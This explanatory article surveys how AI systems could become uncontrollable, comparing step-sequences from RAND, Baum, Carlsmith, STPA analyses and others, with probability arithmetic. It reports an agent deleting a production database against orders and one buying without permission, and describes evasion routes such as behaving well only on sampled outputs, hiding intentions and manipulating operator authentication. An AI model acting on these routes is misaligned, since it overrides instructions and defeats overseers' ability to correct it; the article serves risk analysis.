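# Steps AI systems would have to pass through before they could become uncontrollable

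## What it means to lose control of an AI system

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system whose actions matter to them. The worry is about as old as computing; Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it. It gets so much attention today because losing control could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Some engineers, operations researchers and risk analysts argue that before people lost control of an AI system, it would have to pass through several steps, such as becoming capable enough, acting against its operators and getting beyond their reach.

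### What control consists of

Most writing on the subject never defines control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize this omission in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and define control as the ability to set plausible goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anyone does. A person who buys a ticket in a fair lottery does not control the result either, because they cannot reliably win.

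The definition draws on three older fields. Cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things that Wiener founded in the 1940s, provides the idea of steering towards a goal by watching the results. Control theory is the engineering version, in which one adjusts a system's input to get the desired output. Management control is about how a firm gets people with aims of their own to carry out its strategy.

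A controller needs at least a goal, information and a means of acting. Chin and colleagues arrange the last two in a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If someone wants an office kept within two degrees of 20°C, for example, a thermostat repeatedly measures the room, compares the reading with the target and switches the heating on or off. Without the sensor or the heater, it could not keep the office in that range.

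A complete control loop can still fail if it lacks capacity. A heater too weak for a blizzard will not keep a room warm, and neither will a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the missing quality "requisite variety": a controller needs enough range and speed to respond to any change in its surroundings. A controller that works through others also needs their goals to fit its own. A delivery company sets routes and pays bonuses, but its drivers decide how to drive. The company stays in control as long as the drivers' aims agree with its own wherever one affects the other. Someone who gives an AI agent a week's work is much more like the delivery company than the owner of the thermostat.

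People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, the courts lose some of their ability to reach fair verdicts, even though no AI has taken them over. Chin and colleagues count this as loss of control, and by that definition loss of control is already common. Their definition is too broad for the question of whether people could lose control of an AI system itself, but it still helps show how that could happen. To correct, restrain or shut down a system, somebody has to notice the problem in time, decide to act, and have a means of intervening that is strong enough to work.

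Chin and colleagues also argue that control is relative to a person or group and to a level. For example, a company might lose control of a model it has built while a government can still cut the power to the data centre.

### Misbehaving, unstoppable, powerful

People often use "loss of control" for three different situations. In the first, a system misbehaves but its operators can stop it. In the second, nobody can stop the system, but it is too weak to do much. In the third, nobody can stop the system and it is powerful.

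*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a framework by Whittlestone and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It has three components: misalignment, corrigibility (whether the system lets people correct it) and empowerment. A misaligned system that still lets people correct it is a nuisance or a hazard. If it doesn't let them, it is outside their control, but it threatens everybody only if it is also empowered.

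The first situation has happened many times. In 2025 an AI coding system deleted a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and people easily regained control of it. Gruetzemacher's paper includes a hypothetical example of an unstoppable but weak system. After responders contain a hostile AI, dormant copies survive on scattered devices, and nobody can be sure of having found the last one. The copies can do little without the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that a system needs to operate at global scale. Gruetzemacher would still want them gone before anyone relaxed the containment, because otherwise the crisis would start again. A powerful unstoppable system would hold those resources and keep people from taking them back.

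Distinguishing these cases matters when interpreting evidence. An experiment in which a model resists shutdown tests corrigibility but not empowerment. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in leading models, similarly distinguishes single unsanctioned acts in a controlled setting from loss of control, which requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the present evidence as information about component capabilities, not as a sign that current systems could cause full loss of control.

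Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, has proposed a scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation is a small harm that people can easily contain. OpenAI's Operator agent, told only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, went ahead and bought it without asking.
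- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In "CyberChain Reaction", a fictional scenario from the research organisation RAND, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The example is human extinction.

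To arrive at these categories, Stix and colleagues at Apollo went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They classed eight scenarios as Bounded and four as Strict. None fell below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government list of national-level disasters, so they conclude that Deviation does not really count as loss of control.

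The scale is useful, but it uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on one line from mild and brief to terrible and permanent. That line has no place for the unstoppable but weak case, a system that is impossible to remove but does little harm. The study also excludes human disempowerment, so a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important is hard to place on the scale, although it would be an existential catastrophe.

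Official definitions also differ on whether people could regain control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, includes the unwanted purchase. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a much stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher builds on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery. Planning a response makes sense if recovery is possible but very costly, whereas only work done beforehand is useful if recovery would be impossible.

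### Misalignment and power-seeking

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Alignment is always with a particular person or group. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a model aligned with its developer may refuse a user's instruction, in which case the developer's control reduces the user's control.

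Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal. It does not require ambition or a desire to dominate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument in 2012. Whatever its goal, a system will achieve less of it if it is shut down, and usually more of it with extra money or computing power, so systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that for agents trained by reward, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The theorem concerns optimal behaviour, and whether real training produces systems that behave this way is an empirical question. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics among computer scientists, thinks there is no reason to build machines with such drives.

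The two ideas come apart in practice. The agent that wiped the database did something nobody intended, and it gained nothing by it.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire, but it is not sufficient, since rooms full of oxygen are usually not on fire. A flat battery is sufficient to keep a petrol car from starting, but it is not necessary, since an empty tank will also prevent it.

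Calling physical force a required step means claiming that no AI system could become uncontrollable without commanding it. If the claim is true, reliably blocking that step prevents the outcome, however many other steps the system has taken. This is a large part of the claim's appeal to engineers. The claim does not imply that a system that has taken every step will go on to cause disaster. A single workable route around the step would refute it.

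Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to be present for loss of control: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control. They call this state a necessary precondition, but misalignment or a malfunction must still trigger the loss of control.

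Uuk and colleagues consider eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running). They treat these as necessary contributors to loss of control, but do not combine them into one estimate because nobody has shown that all eight together would be enough to cause it. After rating 19 studies, they judge loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

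The word "necessary" is used loosely here. Uuk and colleagues took their list of properties from published threat models and did not check, for each property, whether people could lose control of a system without it. The Apollo team found no consensus on which capabilities are necessary. In much of this literature, calling a property "necessary" means only that it appears in most of the scenarios people have written.

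Researchers disagree about whether an AI system must be misaligned before people can lose control of it. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, since good safeguards might hold a misaligned system. This implies that people can lose control only of a misaligned system. Stix and colleagues expect that pure malfunctions could still cause loss of control even after somebody had solved alignment. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "aligned". But an engineer who assumed that misalignment was a required step, and guarded only against that, would be unprepared for a malfunction.

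Whether a step is necessary also depends on the outcome being considered. An AI could lock a hospital out of its own computers without any robots, but it might need them to hold out permanently against everyone on Earth.

### Two groups that overlap

Two loose groups argue over which steps are required. Existential-risk researchers study how an existential catastrophe could happen and how to prevent it, whatever they think the odds are. Engineers, operations researchers and risk analysts tend to ask what would have to fail, in what order, and which barrier would stop it.

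The engineering and existential-risk approaches to loss of control overlap. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a hazard analysis from safety-critical engineering (a method for listing in advance how a system could cause harm) to the scenarios that existential-risk researchers worry about. Chiodo, who helped write the cybernetics-based account of control, works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

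Membership also does not determine how worried someone is. Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk, put the danger from unaligned AI at about one in ten over a century, which is alarming but means the catastrophe probably will not happen. Tobias Baumann, who writes on risks of large-scale suffering, put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at roughly 80 to 90%. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni said in September 2026 that AI going rogue was still very far away, while Roman Yampolskiy, who teaches computer science and engineering at the University of Louisville, is at the opposite extreme.

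*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In its example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order and stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from exercise. As the car uses more judgment, the passenger has less control but is better protected from the effects of a bad order. The paper concludes that no arrangement offers both control and safety, and that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI".

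Uuk and colleagues start from the same four types but draw a milder conclusion. They treat the two middle types as the workable range, with a trade-off within it, and define loss of control as failure within that range.

Yampolskiy has since also compared permanent AI safety to perpetual motion, an argument that *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out premise by premise from an interview. He argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more while rewriting itself, and that nobody has ever built such software.

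This argument against guarantees is hard to fault, but it proves less than it seems to. Chin and colleagues point out that no controller of anything has absolute control, and people still run airlines and power stations. Yampolskiy's case depends on another premise, that an existential risk allows no second chance. But Yampolskiy also grants that losing control to AI need not mean an existential catastrophe. If the early failures look like the wiped database, or even like the RAND scenario, people can learn from them, and imperfect control may be enough. A list of required steps is reassuring only if a system would have to take them one after another, where people could see it happening in time to intervene.

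## The sequences that engineers and risk analysts have proposed

The shortest of the proposed sequences does run strictly one step after another. Alan Winfield, a roboticist and professor of electrical engineering at the University of the West of England in Bristol, wrote it in 2014 as a single long sentence of "ifs". Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted it three years later in a column, Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. The chain has five links:

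1. People succeed in building AI equivalent to a human.
2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It manages to improve itself into a superintelligent AI.
4. The superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

If all of that happens, Winfield wrote, "we may well have a problem", though he thought it improbable.

The second link looks like the weakest. Human researchers routinely improve AI models without fully understanding them, mostly by trying things and measuring the results, and an AI could presumably do the same. The fourth link requires less than people tend to remember, since an accident is enough. The fifth link depends on people failing to pull the plug. Winfield doesn't explain why they might fail, but most of the later proposals try to.

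### What the AI would need

Winfield's chain ends at "a problem", whereas a team at RAND asked in 2025 what it would take for AI to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who works on science and technology policy there, proposed the project and carried it out with an engineer and a mathematician. According to Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then did their best to refute it.

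The test was deliberately demanding. Neither the collapse of civilisation nor a plague that spared a few thousand people counted, since a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would ever try. They looked for a way it could do so using each of three familiar threats: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons but not clearly for the other two.

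Along the way they identified four things the AI would need, which Vermeer's article in Scientific American gives in this order:

1. It sets itself the objective of causing extinction.
2. It gains control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It persuades people to help, and hides what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It keeps running without people to support it, because killing the survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse.

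Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of these four would fail. They also thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

The claim that all four are necessary is harder to reconcile with the individual scenarios. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article on the RAND report, gives the minimum requirements for two scenarios. In the pathogen scenario, the AI needs the objective, a way to survive without human maintainers, and a robust way of acting in the physical world, through either human helpers or generally capable robots. In the climate alteration scenario, it needs the objective and the ability to run large-scale chemical manufacturing and to hide its intentions, its actions and their effects.

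The climate list omits survival without maintainers. That makes some sense, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would keep heating the planet after the AI's data centres shut down. Similarly, an AI with enough robots might have less need to persuade anyone. The RAND report states the four as requirements for every scenario, but they look more like a combined list of what the different scenarios need.

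The objective is the most contestable item. RAND's team held that extinction is not plausible unless somebody is deliberately seeking it, since ordinary disasters leave survivors who adapt. Seth Baum, a risk analyst at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks extinction could be a by-product. His paper *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a language model whose only objective is to pick the best next token (a short string of text). The model takes over the world to get more resources for the calculation, turns the planet into a giant factory for choosing tokens, and inadvertently kills everyone. Baum does not present this as a forecast.

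The two positions may be closer than they look. An AI that found people in its way could adopt killing them as an intermediate aim, and RAND's team might well count that as an objective. The remaining dispute would be whether an AI could kill everyone without ever aiming to.

Baum's subject is what he calls a takeover catastrophe. AI systems gain control of the world, so that people can no longer shut them down or decide their own fate, and then use that control in a way that turns out catastrophically. From earlier theoretical work, he collects seven characteristics that might make this possible:

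1. Intelligence amplification: the system increases its own abilities, for example by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code.
2. Strategizing: it makes plans for distant goals that hold up against intelligent opposition.
3. Social manipulation: it gets people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not, by persuasion, trade, deception or threats.
4. Hacking: it finds and exploits security flaws in pursuit of its own goals.
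5. Technology research: it develops new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance, that give it an advantage over people.
6. Economic productivity: it earns money to spend on its goals, or automates so much of the economy that people are no longer needed.
7. Dangerous goals: it pursues something that would lead it to take over, with catastrophic results.

He combines them in a simple formula:

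$$R = P_T(C_1, \dots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

Here $R$ is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, $P_T$ is the probability that the AI is able to take over, and $P_K$ is the probability that it does so catastrophically if it is able to. The first six characteristics all go into $P_T$. Baum leaves the form of the function open, rather than multiplying six separate probabilities, because each ability can help a system gain others. A system that is good at manipulating people can trick them into giving up their passwords, and one that makes money can buy research. A system that lacks one ability may therefore be able to make up for it with another, whereas in Winfield's chain one broken link stops the whole sequence.

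Baum also qualifies the word "needed", writing that the characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient. He does not offer a definitive list because little research exists on the question and because a detailed answer would show malicious people what to build.

The first six abilities come from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which proposed them as requirements for a single system to take over quickly. A slower takeover, in which companies hand more and more of the economy to many connected AI systems, might need fewer. By Baum's analysis, the slow takeover described by the AI researcher Andrew Critch involves only three of the seven: strategizing, social manipulation and economic productivity. Self-improvement matters most in a fast takeover, where one system has to pull far ahead of everyone else. Strategizing is the only ability Baum struggles to imagine a takeover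 without.

Baum then compared the list with the language models of the time and found large gaps, the worst in strategizing. In one test he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense with its words in reverse order, and suggested the pattern noun, verb, noun. GPT-4 answered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". Baum saw much promise only in social manipulation and economic productivity. He judged the probability that those models could take over to be low, perhaps very low, but not zero, because the models might have undiscovered abilities, the list of requirements might be wrong, or the models might be hiding what they could do.

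That comparison is now out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. But Baum also described developments that would have worried him more, and these descriptions remain more relevant than the test results. One was existing language models doing most of the cutting-edge research on new ones. Another was a model carrying out cyberattacks by itself for its own ends, rather than as a tool for human hackers. He recommended that governments watch for such changes and be ready to act more aggressively if they appeared.

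### What would have to fail around it

The requirements so far have mostly been about the machine, but safety engineers tend to start with the people and equipment that are supposed to keep a system within safe limits. Steve Barrett and four colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce took this approach in December 2025, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

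STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a theory of accidents, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method of hazard analysis based on it. Both are associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson. Under STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system were inadequate, whether or not any part of it broke. Older methods of hazard analysis are mostly designed to find broken parts. They fit AI poorly because a model can do exactly what its training taught it to do and still cause harm. In the four steps of STPA, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, lists the ways a control action could be unsafe, and works out why each might happen.

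Barrett and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read chat messages and flag possible bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat.

The control structure is a loop in which human operators control the monitoring system, which includes the AI agent. They observe the system by checking samples of chats, along with the agent's flags and reasons, and by following the news. They act on it by changing its instructions, updating its software or, in an emergency, shutting it down.

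The operators can then go wrong in four ways:

- They fail to act when they should, and leave a failing agent in service.
- They act when they shouldn't, and an unnecessary update causes new errors.
- They act too late.
- They act for the wrong length of time. For example, they take the agent out of service, wrongly decide that it is safe, and put it back.

The last step is to ask why. The agent may have worked out which chats the operators will sample and behave well only in those. The operators may depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using it despite its mistakes. Or an update may take so long to test and approve that the plotters have already changed their code words.

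Only the first of these involves an AI working against the people in charge. In another case, the operators order the agent to flag every message containing a certain word, and the agent rightly ignores the order because it has learned that this would overwhelm the human staff with false alarms. The operators notice and force the change through, which restores their control but makes a missed bomb more likely. The passenger whose car stops on command in the middle of the highway is likewise in control but less safe.

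In the general version of the analysis, an AI with goals of its own may obey a kill-switch command only when doing so doesn't interfere with those goals. It might also manipulate the system that checks who is giving orders, and treat the real operator as an impostor.

STPA works backwards from the hazard to its possible causes, which have no fixed order, so it doesn't give a sequence in Winfield's sense. But Barrett and colleagues do describe how accidents typically develop, an account they take from Leveson. Controls decay over time. An organisation that has gone years without an accident grows complacent, or its staff keep working from an outdated picture of a system that has changed. The weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several of them at once. Looking only at the event that set off the accident would therefore miss most of what went wrong.

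The analysis covers only one control loop, with human controllers, while the system is in operation. Barrett and colleagues leave out groups of AI agents, self-improving systems and AI controllers, all of which are prominent in the scenarios that worry existential-risk researchers. They also leave open whether the method would work at all on an AI far more capable than its operators.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a "failure-mode analysis" published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same way of thinking to the largest outcomes. Their analysis is a conceptual map of what could fail and what might stop it. They do not score each possible failure on how often it would occur and how easily somebody would detect it, as engineers do in a standard procedure with a similar name.

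They examine five properties of an AI acting on its own. Capability is what the system can do, and autonomy is how far it acts without approval at each stage. Access means its channels to the outside world, including people who act on what it writes. Persistence is how long its activity continues. Strategic competence is how well it copes with opponents who respond to its moves. They add misaligned behaviour and weak safeguards to these five properties.

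They say that a system could cause harm without passing through every step. A single brief action could do lasting damage even if the system did not persist, and a system with hardly any autonomy could still help a malicious user.

They then describe how six barriers could fail, in an illustrative order. Technical alignment fails, so the system does not respect its designers' objectives or constraints. Evaluation fails to reveal what the system can do, or nobody acts on the results. Containment fails, which may not involve an escape if operators have already granted the system broad access for convenience. Governance fails, for example when a company recognises the danger but deploys anyway because it expects its competitors to. Intervention fails because the warning comes too late or stopping one component leaves others running. Finally, preservation or recovery fails, and the survivors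 cannot keep or rebuild what a viable future requires.

Any one of these barriers could stop the process if it worked well enough and early enough. A different process might bypass some of them. Human misuse, for example, bypasses the first barrier because the system is doing exactly what its user asked.

Sienicki and Sienicki's framework is most useful for requiring separate evidence for each transition, so that proof of a serious accident is not mistaken for proof of a route to extinction. But they treat none of the five properties as strictly necessary and do not specify how the properties combine, so it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the framework.

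### Carlsmith's premises

Existential-risk researchers have sequences of their own. The best known is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the danger into six premises. They concern systems with three features. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some task that confers real power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans. And it understands the world well enough to see what power over people would gain it. The premises, each of which assumes the ones before it, are that by 2070:

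1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
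6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Baum matches the abilities in Carlsmith's report to the second through sixth of his own characteristics, which leaves only self-improvement unmatched. Carlsmith's argument requires less than Winfield's on this point, since it would hold even if no AI ever improved itself.

Carlsmith's first three premises are about economics and engineering, and the engineers mostly assume those conditions in their lists. Nearly everything on RAND's list would have to happen between the fourth premise and the fifth, as the damage grows from a trillion dollars to the permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith doesn't say how a system would get from one to the other. This makes the argument harder to refute by showing that a particular route can be blocked, but also harder to turn into precautions.

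### What the lists share

The table shows which steps each author includes. "Optional" means that the author lists the step as one possible contributor.

| Step | Winfield | Vermeer (RAND) | Baum | Barrett and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ability | Yes, superintelligence | Implied | Yes, above all strategizing | No minimum | Depends on the route | Yes |
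| Self-improvement | Yes | No | Optional | Outside its scope | Optional | No |
| Incentives to deploy | No | No | No | Optional | Optional | Yes |
| Contrary goals or behaviour | Yes, even by accident | Yes, aimed at extinction | Yes | Optional | On the misalignment route | Yes, unintended power-seeking |
| Deceiving or persuading people | No | Yes | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Escape from correction | Yes | Yes, by hiding | Yes, by definition | Yes, the main subject | Yes, when intervention fails | Implied |
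| Physical power | Resources only | Yes | Optional | No | Optional | Not separately |
| Running without human labour | No | Yes | Optional | No | No | No |
| Failure to recover | No | Yes, no survivors | Not separately | No | Yes | Yes, permanent |
| End point | "A problem" | Extinction | Takeover and catastrophe | Any unacceptable loss | Extinction, collapse or disempowerment | Permanent disempowerment |

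Two steps, escape from correction and contrary goals or behaviour, appear in some form in every column. The second is less firmly required, since Barrett and colleagues list it as only one possible cause, and Sienicki and Sienicki require it on only one of their routes. High ability is the next most common step, but it is not always required either. Barrett and colleagues include a case in which operators lose control because they overestimate a weak AI and rely on it for work it cannot do.

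This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the six columns were independent, because to a fair extent their authors drew on one another or on the same sources. Baum took six of his seven characteristics from Bostrom. Sienicki and Sienicki cite both Carlsmith and Leveson, and Barrett and colleagues use Leveson's method. If a route is missing from the shared sources, it is probably missing from most of the lists too.

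Some requirements appear in only one sequence. Winfield requires an AI that fully understands itself, Vermeer's team requires an explicit aim of causing human extinction, and Carlsmith treats the incentive to deploy as a separate step.

More surprisingly, only the RAND study strictly requires physical power and the ability to run without human labour. These steps involve power stations and spare parts instead of speculation about a machine's goals, so an engineer may find them the most convincing. Baum treats both only as possibilities. Robots are one of several ways his AI might take control, along with hacking into infrastructure and manipulating people over the internet. Replacing human workers is one of two ways it might use its economic productivity.

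Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed five things AI would have to get much better at before people could lose control: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Three of the five are about escaping notice or correction, and none involves factories or a wish to kill anyone.

### Why extinction takes more steps

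RAND's list includes the two physical steps because RAND was asking about extinction. Winfield and Barrett's team describe loss of control, or something milder. Carlsmith describes disempowerment, which people could survive. Baum counts extinction as a catastrophe, but also a large fall in population or living conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki cover extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment, and warn that evidence for one is not evidence for another.

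They also give a formula that separates a disaster from its permanent consequences. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI is involved, $E$ an existential outcome, and $Q$ the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome once the catastrophe has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

As a hypothetical example, if the catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving it, the first term would be 1%. RAND's arguments that humans are scattered and adaptable support a high $Q$, which lowers the estimate of this term. The second term covers outcomes without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent transfer of power to AI. Being scattered doesn't protect humans from these outcomes, because they don't involve killing people.

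The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related objection to RAND's approach in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that the extra steps to extinction offer little protection if they come after people have lost control. An AI that already ruled could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under some pretext. It would also have no reason to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans if people never regained control.

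This is a good reply to anyone who takes the difficulty of killing everybody as evidence that people will keep control. RAND's team imagined an AI working in secret against a world that could still fight back, and an AI that had already taken control would face few of the same obstacles. But the reply assumes that people could not regain control. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and replace its broken machines would have to keep their cooperation, and they might use that time to take back control. The ability to run without human labour could therefore matter for permanent loss of control as well as for extinction, though only RAND's list requires it.

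## Whether a long chain of steps makes the outcome unlikely

RAND's list has four requirements, Winfield's chain has five links and Carlsmith's argument has six premises. Many people conclude from lists like these that the outcome must be unlikely, since so much has to happen first. Michael Shermer, for example, wrote in his Scientific American column that all AI doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of contingencies, "a failure of which at any point would negate the apocalypse".

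This is a conjunctive argument, meaning one that calls an outcome improbable because many separate things must all happen. Its premises are:

1. The outcome can happen only if every one of several steps happens.
2. Each step is uncertain, even assuming that the earlier ones have happened.
3. The probability that all the steps happen is the product of those individual probabilities.
4. The product of several numbers well below one is small.

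The multiplication rule is a theorem. For steps $S_1$ to $S_n$,

$$P(S_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } S_n) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times \dots \times P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1})$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion therefore has to dispute something else: whether the outcome really needs every step, or how uncertain each step still is once the earlier ones have happened.

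### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made public in April 2021, is the best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of all the steps. He gave each of his six premises a probability of coming true by 2070, assuming the earlier premises came true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
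| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic is right, and Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

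The two 40% figures lower the total most. The first concerns the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, and thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it. The second concerns whether the damage would grow until humans lost power. He pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of that.

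Carlsmith considered these estimates very uncertain. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Becoming certain of only two premises, that such systems will be possible and that people will have strong incentives to build them, brings the result close to that, at 9.9%, with his other four numbers unchanged.

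So even a long chain of uncertain steps can leave a risk that few people would accept. Carlsmith called his original estimate of 5% "disturbingly substantive", and an engineer who found that an aircraft had a one-in-twenty chance of crashing would not let it take off.

### Steps with a common cause

Suppose an outcome needs five steps and each is 50% likely. If the steps are independent, so that whether one happens doesn't change the chance of the others, the chance of all five is $0.5^5$, or 3.1%.

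Now suppose there is a 40% chance that we live in a bad world, where AI is hard to make safe and institutions are careless, and that each step is 90% likely there. Otherwise each step is about 23% likely. Averaged over both possibilities, every step is still 50% likely, but the chance of all five is

$$0.4 \times 0.9^5 + 0.6 \times 0.233^5 \approx 0.24$$

This probability is nearly eight times what it would be if the steps were independent, even though the overall estimate for each step is the same. Almost all of it comes from the bad world.

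The multiplication rule still works here if each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so it would be a mistake to use 50% for all five. The first step is 50% likely. Once it has happened, we are probably in the bad world, so the second step is 71% likely, and the remaining three are 84%, 88% and 90% likely. Multiplying those five numbers gives 24% again.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), a written exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Carlsmith suggested that the bad world might be one with very fast or concentrated AI progress, and perhaps one whose civilisation is generally incompetent. He didn't think everything was connected, though, since how hard it is to align AI seems to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well people respond to it.

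Steps can also make later steps less likely. If an AI stole money or seized infrastructure and people then contained it, the scare might lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban. Carlsmith puts a lot of weight on this kind of correction, and mentions that nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. If each step made the next one harder, and the five steps had probabilities of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the chance of all five happening would be about 0.1%.

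If we know only that each of five steps is 50% likely overall, the chance that all five happen could be anything from zero to 50%.

### More than one route

A chain also gives too low an answer if the outcome can happen some other way. Three independent routes with a 3.1% chance each have a combined chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^3 \approx 0.09$$

Common causes have the opposite effect here. If the same conditions open or close all three routes together, the total falls back towards 3.1%.

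This matters for the proposed sequences because many of their steps are optional. Assigning a 50% probability to each of the nine steps mentioned across the sequences and multiplying them would give 0.2%, but no author requires all nine. If only escape from correction and contrary goals were necessary, and those two were enough, multiplying their 50% probabilities would give 25%.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his figure is a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might build and deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. But in his exchange with Soares, he doubted that such scenarios made up close to half the risk, since nearly every story of an AI catastrophe involves strong incentives and a hard alignment problem.

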